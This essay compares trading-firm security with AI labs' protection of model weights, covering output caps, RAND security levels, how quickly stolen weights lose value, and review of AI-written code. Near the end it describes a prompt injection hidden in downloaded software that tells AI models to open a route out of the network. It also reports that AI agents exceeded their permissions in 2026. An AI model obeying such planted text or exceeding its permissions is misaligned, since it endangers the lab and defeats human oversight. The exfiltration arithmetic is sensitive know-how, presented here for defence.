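A thief doesn't need the whole weights file. Models still work decently when each parameter is stored in four bits, so RAND advised labs to assume that a thief would copy the weights in that form. Many models also consist partly of specialised sections, only some of which work on any given piece of text, and a quarter of the file might be enough to be dangerous. Because someone may find further shortcuts, RAND advised labs to assume that a thief would need to copy at most a tenth of the file's size.

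A thief might also copy a model without stealing its weights, by collecting its answers and training another model to imitate them. This method, called distillation, produces a weaker copy but requires taking much less data than the weights contain. A million answers of 2,000 tokens each, at four bytes a token, come to 8 gigabytes.

| What leaves | Size | Time at 1 GB a day |
|---|---|---|
| Trading code in the FBI's first account | 32 MB | 46 minutes |
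| A million answers, for distillation | 8 GB | 8 days |
| A tenth of a 2.8-trillion-parameter file | 280 GB | 280 days |
| A quarter of that model at four bits | 350 GB | 350 days |
| A 1 TB weights file | 1 TB | 1,000 days |
| The whole model at one byte per parameter | 2.8 TB | 2,800 days |

Even the 280 days in the third row give the lab a long time to notice. The cap protects best in research, where RAND proposed a quota of 1 gigabyte a month for each approved researcher and a fixed number of accounts, such as fifty. A thief with one account would need more than eight years to take 100 gigabytes (a terabyte after the tenfold discount). With all fifty, he would need two months, so limiting the number of accounts matters as much as limiting each one. But one account's monthly quota would be enough to copy Aleynikov's 32 megabytes thirty times over.

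A cap on outgoing data is much weaker on a service that the public uses. If 10 million customers each receive 5,000 tokens a day, the answers total about 200 gigabytes. A thief who could use all of that traffic would take a terabyte in five days, and one who hid the weights in 1% of it would need 500 days. This may partly explain why the experts RAND consulted disagreed so strongly about caps. Some thought them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

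A lab has to copy its own weights between data centres and can't wait 1,000 days, so it needs a faster route, which a thief could also try to use. Thiergart and colleagues would require any transfer above the cap to travel on encrypted physical media. A network cap also doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a storage drive, and a terabyte drive is smaller than a phone.

None of this helps protect algorithmic insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say these lack a "size defense", and in this respect a lab's know-how is as exposed as a trader's.

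### Who is attacking

In the trading cases, the accused were employees, former employees or rival firms, and the motive was money. A firm can influence them with deferred pay, paid leave and the threat of a lawsuit. These do little against an intelligence service, which isn't paid by the firm and doesn't need to profit from what it takes.

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways of stealing weights, from guessing passwords to extortion and military takeover. Eight were probably out of reach for criminals and insiders but feasible for states. States also spread the cost of their tools over many targets. If a state spends $500,000 to find an unknown flaw in a web browser and uses it on fifty targets, the flaw costs $10,000 per target, and using it on one more costs almost nothing.

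The 2024 report introduced the five security levels that RAND later adapted for algorithmic insights. A system at a given level should probably stop the matching group of attackers and all the weaker ones.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers, outside security testing |
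| 3 | Criminal groups, insiders, industrial spies | Narrow interfaces, two-person approval, two independent layers of defence |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Output caps built into hardware, no phones near the weights, four layers |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Fully isolated networks, eight layers |

An independent layer should hold even if all the others fail. The levels are a rough guide, not a certification, and the experts agreed much more about the first two than the last two. Some thought level three would be enough against anybody, while others thought nothing could seriously hinder a top state operation.

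Aleynikov at Goldman, Yihao Ben Pu at Citadel and Linwei Ding at Google were all insiders of the kind that level three is meant to stop, and all three took files out. Trading firms' experience is useful up to about level three, partly as a record of what fails. The firms offer no example for levels four and five, as Leopold Aschenbrenner more or less conceded when he limited his comparison to ordinary espionage.

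In 2024, RAND judged level five impossible. Thiergart and colleagues are trying to make it possible by 2028 or 2029, and published a draft in March 2026. They assume an attacker equal to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion, and they want labs to be able to switch to level five within six months of deciding to. The draft covers buildings and chips first because they take years to prepare. It reports that the protections in Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend partly on the ordinary processor beside them, and that commercial designs don't cover physical attacks.

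Vetting is harder to buy. The draft has five tiers of background checks and monitoring, which Thiergart and colleagues call the strongest version of government clearance that a private company can manage, though they leave open whether it is strong enough. A trading firm rarely has to ask whether a new employee works for a foreign government.

### How long the secret is worth keeping

A trading signal loses value as others find it, so a year of garden leave can be enough to protect it. A stolen model also loses value, because other developers release comparable ones. Since January 2026, the most capable open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by four months on average, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The gap on its capabilities index averaged 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

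If that average holds, a frontier model stolen on its release date would stay ahead of freely downloadable models for about four months. By this measure, the weights lose their value faster than a trading signal whose value halves every year, which would still have 79% of its value after four months.

The lag may be longer than four months. *How far behind are open models*, a forum post that compares public and private tests, suggests that the gap is almost twice what public benchmarks show, which would make it nearly eight months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking skills at six to seven months in October 2026. Some secrets have presumably leaked and some developers have learned from others' outputs, so these figures can't show how long a well-guarded lab would stay ahead.

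Model weights are large and lose their value quickly, so a cap on outgoing data can protect them if it makes theft slower than that loss. Under the cap of 1 gigabyte a day, a thief who needed 280 gigabytes and started at release would finish in about nine months, when an equally good model would probably be free. A trading firm can't rely on this, because its code is small enough to be stolen within an hour. But the weights exist before release, and a thief who started two months early would finish about seven months after it. By the longer estimate of the lag, no equally good model would be free yet, so a careful lab would set the cap lower. A thief with lasting access could also keep up by stealing each new model in turn.

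The serious objection is that a dangerous capability stays dangerous after others catch up. A trading signal earns little once every fund knows it, because competition removes the profit, but a model that can break into a hospital's network is as useful to the tenth criminal as to the first. The weights may therefore lose their commercial value within months and still be dangerous.

A lab shouldn't relax its protection of an old model on a schedule, as a trading firm might with an old signal. It should first check whether somebody could get the same dangerous help elsewhere. Once a free model has the same capability, a criminal can download it, and guarding the old file protects nobody. But the average lag doesn't show that any particular capability has become free. An open model might match a closed one on general tests and still be much worse at designing a pathogen, and the competitors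 who catch up may also keep their own weights closed.

### Who wrote the code

Separation of duties relies on two people having separate interests. At a trading firm, the engineer who releases a researcher's code doesn't share the researcher's bonus, could be fired for helping with a fraud, and may notice something the researcher missed.

At some labs, a model now writes most of the code. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code that the company merged into production in May. Anthropic's leaders have given estimates of 90% or more, but those include scripts and experimental code. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day in the second quarter as in 2024, though the company thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

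Engineers still direct and review the work, and Anthropic describes human review as a new bottleneck. If an engineer spent an hour a day reviewing code in 2024 and review time grew in proportion to the amount of code, reviewing would now take eight hours a day.

Anthropic has an automated Claude reviewer read proposed changes before they merge. When the company ran the reviewer on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. But the company describes those bugs as mistakes its engineers had missed, so the test is mainly evidence that Claude can check people's work. A lab now mostly needs to know how often one copy of Claude catches a fault that another copy wrote.

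How much a second review adds depends on how far the reviewers' mistakes overlap. Suppose ten changes in a month contain a serious fault, and the reviewing model and a human reviewer each catch half of them. If their misses are unrelated, about 2.5 faults get through. If they miss the same ones, five get through and the second review has added nothing. Two copies of one model are likely to share more mistakes than two people do, because they have the same training.

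Deliberate faults are worse. An attacker might hide an instruction in downloaded software, telling any AI model that reads it to open a route out of the network. If the instruction fools the copy of the model that writes the change, it may well fool the copy that reviews it. The log would show an author and an approver, but the attacker would need only one trick, whereas at a trading firm he would have to deceive or bribe two people. An unauthorised change also need not start with a person, since AI agents at more than one lab exceeded their permissions during 2026.

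Thiergart and colleagues count misbehaving models as a kind of insider threat. They expect defences against states to cover much of it, and the first version of their standard has no measures specific to models. In the meantime, a lab could treat a model's review as another automated test that code has to pass, not as an approval. The engineer who asked Claude for the change would count as its author, and a different person would approve it, with the power to refuse it and responsibility for the decision. Nobody could approve every change this way at eight times the volume, so the lab would have to reserve human approval for changes that touch the weights, the exits or the review system itself.

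A lab could also use a reviewer built on a different model. It wouldn't want to send its code to a competitor, but it could run an open-weight model on its own machines. That model would be some months behind and might find fewer faults, but it might find some that two copies of Claude both miss. The lab could measure this by planting known faults in a batch of changes and recording which ones each reviewer misses.

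A delay would also help. At level four, RAND suggested that any change to the code controlling access to the weights should wait at least 24 hours between proposal and release, so that several people can see and block it. RAND meant the rule to stop a thief who takes over several employees' computers and uses them to propose and approve a change overnight. A model can write and review a change in minutes, which makes the wait more useful than it was in 2024.

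Trading firms that let models write their code will have the same trouble with approvals. But a firm with a gateway can still limit the loss from a bad change, even one that neither its author nor its reviewer understood. A lab can limit the loss of weights this way only where it can cap outgoing data tightly enough, which for now is easier on its research machines than on its public service.
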